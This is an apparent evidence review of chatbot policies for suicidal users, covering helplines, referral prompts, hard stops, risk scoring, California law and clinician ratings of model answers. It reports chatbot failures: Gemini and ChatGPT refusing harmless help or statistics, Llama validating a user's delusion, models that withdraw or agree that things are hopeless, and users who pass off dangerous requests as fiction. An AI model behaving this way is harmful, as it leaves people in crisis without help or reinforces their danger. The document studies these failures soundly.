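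The most robust study of what happens during calls was a randomised trial across the US network in 2008 and 2009. Crisis centres took turns to train their counsellors in a suicide intervention method called ASIST while monitors listened silently to 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). The trial shows that what counsellors do affects callers, but not whether calling is better than not calling, because everyone in it had called.

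Quality varies between helplines. When monitors listened to 1,431 calls to American helplines in 2003 and 2004, the people answering didn't ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and about one call in six fell below minimum standards. In a 2014 study of Californian hotlines, counsellors asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the national network and 52% of calls at other centres. A developer therefore has to choose which helplines to list, and studies of the better ones may not apply to the rest.

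Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Almost all (97.7%) felt the call had helped, and 88.1% felt it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Three callers thought it had made things slightly worse. However, 40.8% had thought about suicide since the call.

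These callers' opinions deserve some weight, but people tend to call at their worst moments, and some would have felt better two weeks later anyway. Callers also can't know what they would have done without the call. The sample probably makes the service look better than it is, because counsellors did not recruit anyone who needed emergency services.

Evidence on deaths became available in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes an analysis in JAMA by Patel, Liu and Jena. The Lifeline switched to 988 in July 2022, with more than $1.5 billion in extra funding. Using death rates since 1999, the researchers projected 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 between the switch and the end of 2024. The actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower (confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

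The researchers found no similar fall in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines. In the ten American states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, suicides were 18.2% below projection. In the ten where calls grew least, by 24%, suicides were 10.6% below projection. This looks like a dose-response pattern, but a straight line through those two points would put suicides about 9% below projection in a state with no growth in calls, which suggests that much of the fall had other causes. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, points out that states with higher uptake may also have invested more in suicide prevention generally.

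Chatbot users may prefer typing to calling. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) mapped 24 studies, including seven of text-based services. Telephone and text counselling both reduced distress, mostly in the short term. The exception was a moderated peer forum, where 12% of surveyed users felt worse afterwards. Spahn and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the studies. Gould and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 67% of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful. They note that part of the gap between chat users' and callers' ratings may arise because chat users completed automated surveys rather than interviews.

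Anthropic tells Claude's users that studies "consistently show that crisis counseling reduces distress". This fairly summarizes the short-term findings but leaves out how few of the studies had control groups.

### Whether a prompt leads people to make contact

Platforms were showing crisis lines automatically long before chatbots were popular, but *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had examined whether young people use them.

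The best-known trial took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where users helped one another to reframe stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) studied 1,580 people whose posts the app's classifiers and moderators had flagged as signs of a crisis. Everybody saw a list of crisis services. The control group then went back to the app, while the treatment group was asked how likely they were to use the services. Of those asked, 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. Someone afraid that a helpline would send the police, for example, learned that this happens in under 1% of cases.

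Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group reported having used a crisis service. That is one extra person for every 11 who received the intervention. But 59% of participants never answered the follow-up questions. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. Participants also reported their use of services to an app that had just encouraged them to seek help. Morris co-founded Koko.

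The trial's main limitation for developers is that both groups saw the crisis lines. It tested an addition to the prompt, so it can't show how many people would have sought help with no prompt at all.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial of a similar idea with a better measure, whether people clicked through to the helpline. The researchers recruited people who had taken a self-test on the national helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to call. They randomly assigned 1,222 people to read either a message tailored to their reason for not calling or the site's standard advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group did rate themselves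 as more likely to call later, so measuring only intentions would have made the message look effective.

Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the helpline's contact page, but about a third of each group in the Dutch trial did. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The comparison is weak because people who volunteer for a study may differ from other visitors, but it suggests that the placement of a link could matter more than its wording, which developers could easily test.

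### Whether a chatbot's referral changes what users do

A chatbot could do better than a static list because it can ask what is putting someone off and respond to the answer. It could also do worse, because a referral directs people away from the help they chose. The most common reason Koko users gave for avoiding crisis services was "I just want to chat" (53%), which a chatbot already lets them do. In a survey of Americans under 50, Ueda-Ballmer found that far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

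The closest test is of ResourceBot, a much simpler program that uses fixed rules rather than generative AI. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks, surveying them six times a day on their phones. Whenever someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent, ResourceBot offered crisis services and answered common objections. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. They mostly thought the services would not help, wanted to cope alone or felt calling would take too much effort.

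This result is weaker evidence against the referral tool than it first appears, because the threshold was low, so many of the 36 may not have been in a crisis, and there was no control group. But it does show that people can engage with a referral tool without following the referral. A developer who counted responses to its banner would be measuring a possibly poor surrogate outcome.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement and Anthropic's help page do not report how many users contact a helpline after a referral. Privacy makes this harder to measure, since Anthropic does not share conversations with helplines. Anthropic could still count clicks and, as Koko did, ask users a few hours later whether they had used a crisis service.

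### A GRADE table for the rule

The ratings and recommendations that follow are this report's own illustration of how a panel might assess the rule.

| PICO | The rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Users whose messages suggest suicidal thoughts |
| Intervention | A supportive reply that includes a local crisis line |
| Comparison | The same reply without a crisis line |
| Critical outcomes | Suicide and suicide attempts; distress over the following days; harm from the referral |

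Contact with a helpline is a surrogate outcome, but it appears in the next table because the rule cannot work without it.

| What would have to be true | Main evidence | Starting level | Reasons for rating down | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers become less distressed | Before-and-after studies; interviews | Low | Risk of bias: few control groups, selective recruitment | Very low |
| Helplines prevent suicides | Analysis of deaths after the launch of 988 | Low | Risk of bias: other changes in the same years. Indirectness: whole populations, not callers | Very low |
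| A prompt leads people to make contact | Koko and Dutch trials | High | Risk of bias: many dropouts. Indirectness (two levels): both groups saw a crisis line | Very low |
| A chatbot's referral has the same effect | ResourceBot study | Low | Risk of bias: no control group. Indirectness: no generative AI. Imprecision: 36 people | Very low |
| The referral does little harm | Lifeline interviews | Low | Risk of bias: no callers who needed emergency services | Very low |

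Some of these ratings are debatable. A more lenient panel might leave the first row at "low", because distress fell during single calls in several countries. The overall rating would stay the same, because it depends on the lowest-rated critical outcome. A rating of "very low" means that the rule's effect is very uncertain, not that the rule fails.

A panel would normally make only a conditional recommendation on evidence this weak, but the exception for life-threatening situations seems to apply when a user describes a suicide plan or an intention to act. The 988 analysis and the interviews with callers weakly suggest that crisis lines help, and the harms don't seem serious enough to rule out offering one, because a person can ignore a phone number. The main fear is an unwanted visit from the police, which 42.5% of the reluctant Koko users who chose a reason mentioned, but such visits are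 rare. A panel could therefore strongly recommend offering a crisis line to these users, and a developer could reasonably make this a hard rule.

The argument is weaker for someone who mentions a bleak mood or is writing a sad story, because there may be no threat to life. These cases better suit a conditional recommendation, and therefore a default that users can change. Anthropic would rather show its banner too often than too rarely. This is sensible if false alarms are harmless, but Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people start to ignore static messages as they get used to them, and may hide suicidal thoughts if they expect an unwanted intervention.

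A panel would also have to consider the cost to helplines. Showing a phone number costs a developer almost nothing, but helplines have to pay for staff to answer the calls. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a referral led one in a hundred to make contact, helplines worldwide would receive 15,000 extra contacts a week. Contacts with 988 were already 11.5% higher in early 2026 than a year before, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). The JAMA researchers estimate that funding falls short of demand in nearly half of the states. Equity is a further concern because the federal government ended the Lifeline's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025. That group had made up about a tenth of contacts, and the same referral may now help them less.

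Further research is still possible under this recommendation, although strong recommendations can discourage it. Like Koko, developers could show everyone a crisis line and randomise its wording, its placement or what happens next.

### Ending the conversation or continuing it

Developers disagree most about what happens next. Some systems respond to suicidal messages with a "hard stop", giving a crisis number and refusing to continue. Google had a hard-stop policy for Gemini in February 2026.

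Clinicians object that a hard stop withdraws support just when someone asks for it. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis amounts to abandonment and may itself be harmful. They quote McBain and colleagues, who call hard stops a possible "missed opportunity". A hard stop also doesn't personally connect the user to further help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which "warm handoffs", where a provider personally connects the patient to the next service, were significantly more effective than electronic referrals.

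Helpline research gives this objection some indirect support. In Gould and colleagues' interviews, callers who felt more engaged with their counsellor were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. But callers who were already recovering may have remembered their counsellors more favourably, and warmth from a model may not have the same effect as warmth from a trained person. None of these studies compared a hard stop with a continued conversation, so the clinical objection rests mostly on expert judgement.

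Developers have reasons for caution that helplines do not. OpenAI has admitted that safeguards weaken in long exchanges. Saltz and Leibowicz add that models trained on human approval tend to agree with users, which could mean agreeing that a situation is hopeless. Determined users can also disguise a request for dangerous information as fiction or research. A hard stop prevents all of these failures within that conversation, though the user can open a new one or go to another chatbot. Developers also have a legal motive, since a transcript that ends with a crisis number is easier to defend in court than one that continues for hours.

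Which policy is better depends on how likely the model is to fail if it continues the conversation. That likelihood has been changing quickly, so a hard stop that was prudent for a model in 2024 may do more harm than good in its successor. On this report's reading, a panel could conditionally recommend continuing the conversation after a referral if the developer has tested the model in long conversations about suicide. The panel could not invoke the life-threatening exception for either policy, because life is at risk under both and there is too little evidence that either is safer.

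### Safety plans and the contracts they replaced

If the conversation continues, the model could, for example, help the user with a safety plan, a short document that a suicidal person writes with a clinician's help. It lists the person's warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

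For decades many clinicians relied instead on a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promised not to attempt suicide, often for a set period. Drye, Goulding and Goulding first proposed such statements in 1973 to assess risk. Clinicians came to use them to prevent suicide, although no trial had shown that they did. In *Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota* (2000), Kroll found that 57% of the psychiatrists who responded used them. Of those, 41% had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to one. This shows that agreeing to a contract does not guarantee a patient's safety, but it does not prove that contracts cause harm, because patients who sign them are already at high risk. Critics also feared that contracts gave clinicians false reassurance and gave patients a reason to hide their thoughts.

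A direct comparison came much later, when Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 97 soldiers to a contract or to a crisis response plan, which closely resembles the safety plan (*Effect of Crisis Response Planning vs. Contracts for Safety on Suicide Risk in U.S. Army Soldiers*, 2017). Over six months, an estimated 19% of the contract group and 5% of the planning group attempted suicide. Only eight soldiers made attempts, so the true difference could be much smaller.

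The main study of safety planning itself was larger but not randomised. In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (2018), Stanley, Brown and colleagues followed 1,640 patients at nine hospitals for American veterans. Five hospitals offered a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and four provided usual care. Within six months, 3.0% of patients at the hospitals offering the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the others (odds ratio 0.56, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study could not separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

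Claude's crisis banner can now link to a safety plan tool from Koko, which has since become a nonprofit. Users complete it alone in about five minutes, with no clinician and no follow-up calls. Anthropic describes safety planning as "widely recommended", which is true of the clinical version. The veterans' study is quite indirect evidence for the digital version, and the follow-up calls might have produced most of the benefit. In Gould and colleagues' study, callers who had made a plan for future crises were more likely to feel that the call had stopped them from killing themselves (73% said "a lot", compared with 57% of those without a plan), but they were about as likely as the others to have suicidal thoughts again.

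A panel might still conditionally recommend offering the tool, since it is free, quick and probably low in risk. A rule that the model ask users to promise to stay safe until tomorrow would be harder to justify. It would sound caring, and clinicians rating the model's answers might well approve of it, as many earlier clinicians approved of no-suicide contracts.

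## Sorting users by suicide risk

Showing a helpline banner only requires deciding whether a user seems suicidal. Many clinical services also rank people by how much danger they appear to be in and vary their care accordingly. A developer could copy this practice by having a model treat "high-risk" users differently from "low-risk" ones. Clinicians have ranked patients this way for decades, and researchers have repeatedly checked the results.

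### The Columbia scale and risk groups

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a structured assessment of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a study in Nairobi that used the scale, describes its four parts. The first grades the severity of a person's thoughts:

1. a wish to be dead
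2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
4. an intention to act
5. an intention to act, with a plan

The second part covers the intensity of the thoughts, such as how often they come and whether the person can control them. The third records behaviour, including preparations and actual, interrupted and aborted attempts. The fourth rates how much physical harm any attempt caused or could have caused.

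Risk stratification uses this information about a person's present and past to forecast their suicide risk. Staff use a scale, a checklist or their own impression to place each patient in a low, medium or high risk group. High-risk patients typically get priority for hospital admission, close observation or more intensive treatment at home, according to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

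### How well the groups predict suicide

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of lower-risk patients. The high-risk label therefore has some predictive value, but more than 94% of high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the patients who did were in the lower-risk group. Predictions were no more accurate in newer studies than in older ones, and publication bias probably makes them look more accurate than they are.

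*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and McGill, 2018) found much the same for scales. Of the people a scale rated as high risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% harmed themselves. The second figure is higher mainly because self-harm is far more common than suicide.

A scale can miss few deaths by labelling nearly everyone as at risk. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* compared four scales in 3,962 people, 18 of whom died by suicide within six months. The SAD PERSONS scale rated 12 of the 18 as low risk. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule rated only two as low risk, but it also rated 89% of the survivors as moderate or high risk, so its ratings barely distinguished those who died from those who survived.

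So far, machine learning has predicted suicide no better than the older scales. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of algorithms, most of which used medical records. In studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide, and of all the people flagged, about 6% died by suicide.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 statistical models, but researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients. Five of those 14 performed well. Poor research may therefore explain some of the field's failures, although one of the reviewers, Seena Fazel, helped develop one of the better models. Even a good statistical model needs information that a chatbot rarely has. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors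 of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to this history.

### Why English and American guidance differ

In its guideline *Self-harm* (2022), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells health service staff not to use scales or risk groups to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a "risk formulation", an account of the person's dangers, strengths and circumstances that informs a care plan.

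NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in 2025, extends this advice to all mental health practitioners in England and calls fixed risk groups "unacceptable". It reports that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because a large group with a low death rate can still account for most deaths. If staff labelled 5% of patients as high risk and the death rates matched those in Large and colleagues' analysis, about three-quarters of the deaths would occur in the lower-risk group. The statistic does show that a service which reserves its help for high-risk patients will not help most of the people who die.

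NICE had little formal evidence for its advice. Its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies that compared patients' outcomes with and without risk assessment, and found none. It included two studies that compared different kinds of staff making the assessments, and rated their evidence as low to moderate quality using a modified version of GRADE. The committee based most of its recommendations on its own experience, including its concern that services deny care to people they label low risk. It did not call for more research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

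In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that nobody has tested whether patients are denied care more often when clinicians use scales than when they rely on judgement alone. They also criticise NHS England for applying the advice to a wider population without a new review of the evidence.

In our reading, NICE's recommendation was discordant in GRADE's terms, but its case against prediction was stronger than its review suggests. The review left out existing meta-analyses of predictive accuracy because it covered only patients' outcomes. NICE's argument about harm, however, does rest on expert judgement.

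American bodies are more supportive of scales. In a 2024 guideline described by Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treat screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. They also caution that the effect of prediction models on suicide rates is still unknown, and call for research. According to Spittal and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force, however, does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care.

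Part of the disagreement arises because screening and prediction are different tasks. Screening is meant to identify whether somebody has suicidal thoughts now, whereas NICE objects to predicting what people will do and using those predictions to ration care. NHS England itself tells practitioners to ask about suicidal thoughts, intentions and plans.

### Detection, prediction and rare events

The Columbia scale has been more accurate at identifying people who had already attempted suicide than at predicting attempts. *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* reports that the original version had 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity in identifying past attempters. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly rules out. When researchers used the Korean version to predict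 attempts, its sensitivity was 58.6% and its specificity 79.6%.

Even detection produces many false alarms when the thing being detected is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in every million. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

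The table compares this with two predictions for the same number of users. Both use the average accuracy Spittal and colleagues found in studies that followed patients over time, and the yearly rates they give for the general population (1.5% for self-harm and 0.01% for suicide). The weekly figure assumes self-harm is spread evenly over the year.

| Task | True cases | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
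|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect explicit signs this week | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Predict self-harm in the next week | 288 | 133 | 155 | 49,986 | 0.3% |
| Predict suicide in the next year | 100 | 45 | 55 | 49,995 | 0.1% |

Suicide attempts are only some of the cases of self-harm, so predicting attempts alone would go worse than the second row suggests.

The main obstacle is that suicide is rare. If a tool could predict it with the detector's 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Prediction is also harder than detection. A detector looks for something a user has already typed, but many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan to do so even minutes earlier, according to NHS England. Users who have just described a plan are in more danger than average, so predictions about them would be right more often. To measure how much more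 often, a developer would have to find out what happened to them, which it can rarely do from its chat logs.

Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 10,000 to about 1,000, and 57% of the detector's flags would be right. But a stricter detector usually misses more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. The original detector in the example would flag 1.1% of users, so counting its flags would give more than seven times the true number of suicidal users.

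Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It is probably high enough for showing a crisis banner, which people can ignore, but far too low for suspending an account. Anthropic also designed its system to react to fiction about suicide and to users who want to help somebody else, so some of its flags are not meant to identify people at risk.

A GRADE panel could reach different conclusions about two uses of risk levels (these judgements are this report's own illustration). The first is giving less support to users whom the model rates as low risk. No study in NICE's review tested an equivalent practice in hospitals, so the certainty of the evidence would be very low. However, GRADE allows a strong recommendation despite such evidence when one option is clearly safer, as offering a crisis line regardless of rating is, so a panel could strongly recommend that a low rating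 never remove the crisis line. The second use is adding caution as signs of danger accumulate, for example by refusing details that would otherwise be harmless. A panel could conditionally recommend this, because a mistake would do the user less harm.

### Asking the user

Nearly nine in ten of the detector's flags are wrong, so a model needs a way to tell which ones. The simplest is to ask the person whether they are thinking of suicide. Many people, including some clinicians, long believed that this question could plant the idea. If they were right, a model that asked everyone flagged would put thousands of people at risk to identify the much smaller number who are thinking of suicide.

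Researchers have tested whether asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould, Marrocco and colleagues randomly assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, all the students answered questions about suicide. Of those who had seen such questions in the first survey, 4.7% reported having suicidal thoughts since then, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who had depression symptoms or had previously attempted suicide seemed, if anything, to do better after being asked. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), by Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, none of which found a statistically significant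 increase in suicidal thoughts.

This evidence is better than most of what developers have, because it includes a large randomised trial that directly tested the feared harm. It cannot rule out a small effect. A panel would probably lower its rating for indirectness, because a single survey differs from a chatbot that raises the subject every evening. Still, the evidence clearly favours letting a model ask a worried-sounding user about suicide over forbidding it.

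NHS England now advises practitioners to talk about suicide openly and to ask open questions about what is on the person's mind, rather than leading ones such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" This advice on wording would be easy to try in a chatbot. NHS England also warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, so a model should not withdraw a crisis line because a user answers "no".

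### What California requires

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to measure suicidal ideation (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general-purpose chatbots. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, which includes referring them to a crisis service, and must publish its details.

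From July 1, 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports cover how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. The same section requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define. The July 2027 date applies only to the reports.

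The reports need not include any measurement of suicidal ideation. An earlier version of the bill would have made operators report how often they detected it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law instead requires them to report the number of referrals. That number is hard to interpret because it would rise if more users were in crisis, but also if an operator made its detector more sensitive.

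The earlier version would also have required a count of how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user, as though raising the subject were a warning sign. The final wording about prohibiting responses could have a similar effect if cautious lawyers read it as a reason to stop models from asking about suicide. Products would then be designed around a fear that the trials do not support.

Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. But the law requires operators to measure ideation, which is detection, so the poor record of predictive scales need not stop a method from qualifying as evidence-based. The Columbia scale's questions about ideation are an obvious candidate if a chatbot puts them to users directly. Lindh, Waern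 and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, noted that researchers had tested the scale's predictions mainly in young Americans, but that is a smaller problem when the scale is used only to detect ideation.

Most operators will prefer a classifier that reads ordinary messages. On this report's reading, it would deserve the label if the operator checked it against a better measure and published the results. For example, the operator could invite a sample of flagged and unflagged users to answer the Columbia questions, then report the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The answers would also show how many users have suicidal thoughts that they never type. Having clinicians label transcripts would be cheaper, but clinicians sometimes disagree and can see only what the user wrote.

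The classifier would also have to recognise the milder end of the Columbia scale. Hanson describes a test in which a user wondered about death but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as philosophy and offered no crisis resources. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers roughly the top two of the scale's five levels, so it does not measure suicidal ideation as a whole.

These uncertainties could be expensive, because people harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Privacy law, however, gives companies a reason to avoid inferring users' suicide risk. Hanson notes that a conclusion about someone's mental state can count as protected health data in states such as Washington, even if an algorithm inferred it.

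### How chatbots handle levels of risk

McBain and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether chatbots distinguish levels of suicide risk (results summarised in HealthDay, 2025). Clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels, from very low to very high risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

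The chatbots did well at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and no chatbot directly answered a very high-risk one. They did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Saltz and Leibowicz add that Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and that ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's refusal could keep a person from finding help.

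McBain and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to risky questions, not how they respond to people at risk. The same factual question could come from a student or from somebody in danger, and a single message seldom shows which. The study appeared in August 2025, so the models it tested are now well over a year old. It is stronger evidence that questions of intermediate risk are difficult to handle than that current models handle them badly.

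Later tests used whole conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a November 2025 assessment in which Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit statements of crisis, but often missed warning signs that emerged over many messages. In another 2025 study, Judd and colleagues found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which suggests that a model can detect danger and still respond by withdrawing.

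OpenAI has since tried to address signs of risk that appear gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A request that looks innocent on its own may look different if the same user described a suicide plan the day before. A separate model writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

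In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more, because a false note about suicidal intent could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

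The summaries are closer to the formulations that NICE recommends than to the risk groups it rejects, because OpenAI designed them to record facts rather than assign a risk level. They also expire, which partly answers the NICE committee's complaint that risk groups treat danger as fixed. Mental health professionals helped OpenAI decide how long ChatGPT should take earlier signs into account, but the announcement does not give the period or cite research behind it. ChatGPT will miss dangers that build up over weeks if the period is too short, and may keep refusing ordinary requests from people who have recovered if it is too long. OpenAI could compare several periods in a randomised trial if it also asked users how they were doing.

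## Using clinicians' ratings as the measure of a good answer

Developers rarely find out what happens to users after a worrying conversation. Instead, they usually ask clinicians whether the model's answer was good, then train and test the model on those ratings. This is quick, and it catches gross errors. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal his magical powers, and Meta's Llama suggested creating a protective barrier. Clinicians can reject that answer without evidence from a trial. Their ratings are less reliable for choosing between answers that all seem reasonable, and most rules concern choices of that kind.

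### OpenAI's scores

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that when clinicians judged whether the same answers were desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and reported that the August version complied with OpenAI's taxonomy in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%.

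Those compliance figures came from AI graders, not clinicians, who checked the answers against OpenAI's policy, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% was low by design. Such a test tends to overstate the next model's improvement, because some of the earlier failures were due to chance. When clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on similar conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired answers. The rise from 27% to 92% compliance amounts to 89% fewer non-compliant answers, although the two comparisons used different baselines.

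OpenAI has since introduced harder tests, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a published account of a model's safety tests) for an August update, reports the share of messages that complied with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on mental health, 96.1% on emotional reliance and 90.1% on self-harm. These figures are not comparable with the 92%, and they count messages rather than conversations. If violations were independent, a model that scored 98.1% would violate policy at least once in about a third of conversations with 20 replies. Violations probably cluster, so the true share would be lower.

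OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test and improved significantly in self-harm conversations where no single message reveals the danger.

### What percentage agreement hides

Two clinicians who agree on 74% of answers may agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. If each approved 80% of answers at random, both would approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%.

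Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If each clinician approved only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's range.

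| Answers each clinician approves | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

By the usual convention, a kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement at best, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair", but its announcement gives neither a kappa nor the share of answers they approved, so the true level could be anywhere from slight to moderate.

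Disagreement between clinicians matters most for bad answers. If two clinicians rate the same 100 answers, each approves 80, and they agree on 74, then they both approve 67 and both reject 7. Each clinician therefore rejects 20 answers, 13 of which the other approves. A developer that removed every answer one clinician rejected would have removed a rather different set if it had hired the other.

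Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction, understating agreement when raters approve almost every answer. If two clinicians each approve 95% of answers and agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. Developers should therefore publish the raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the share of answers that raters approved.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

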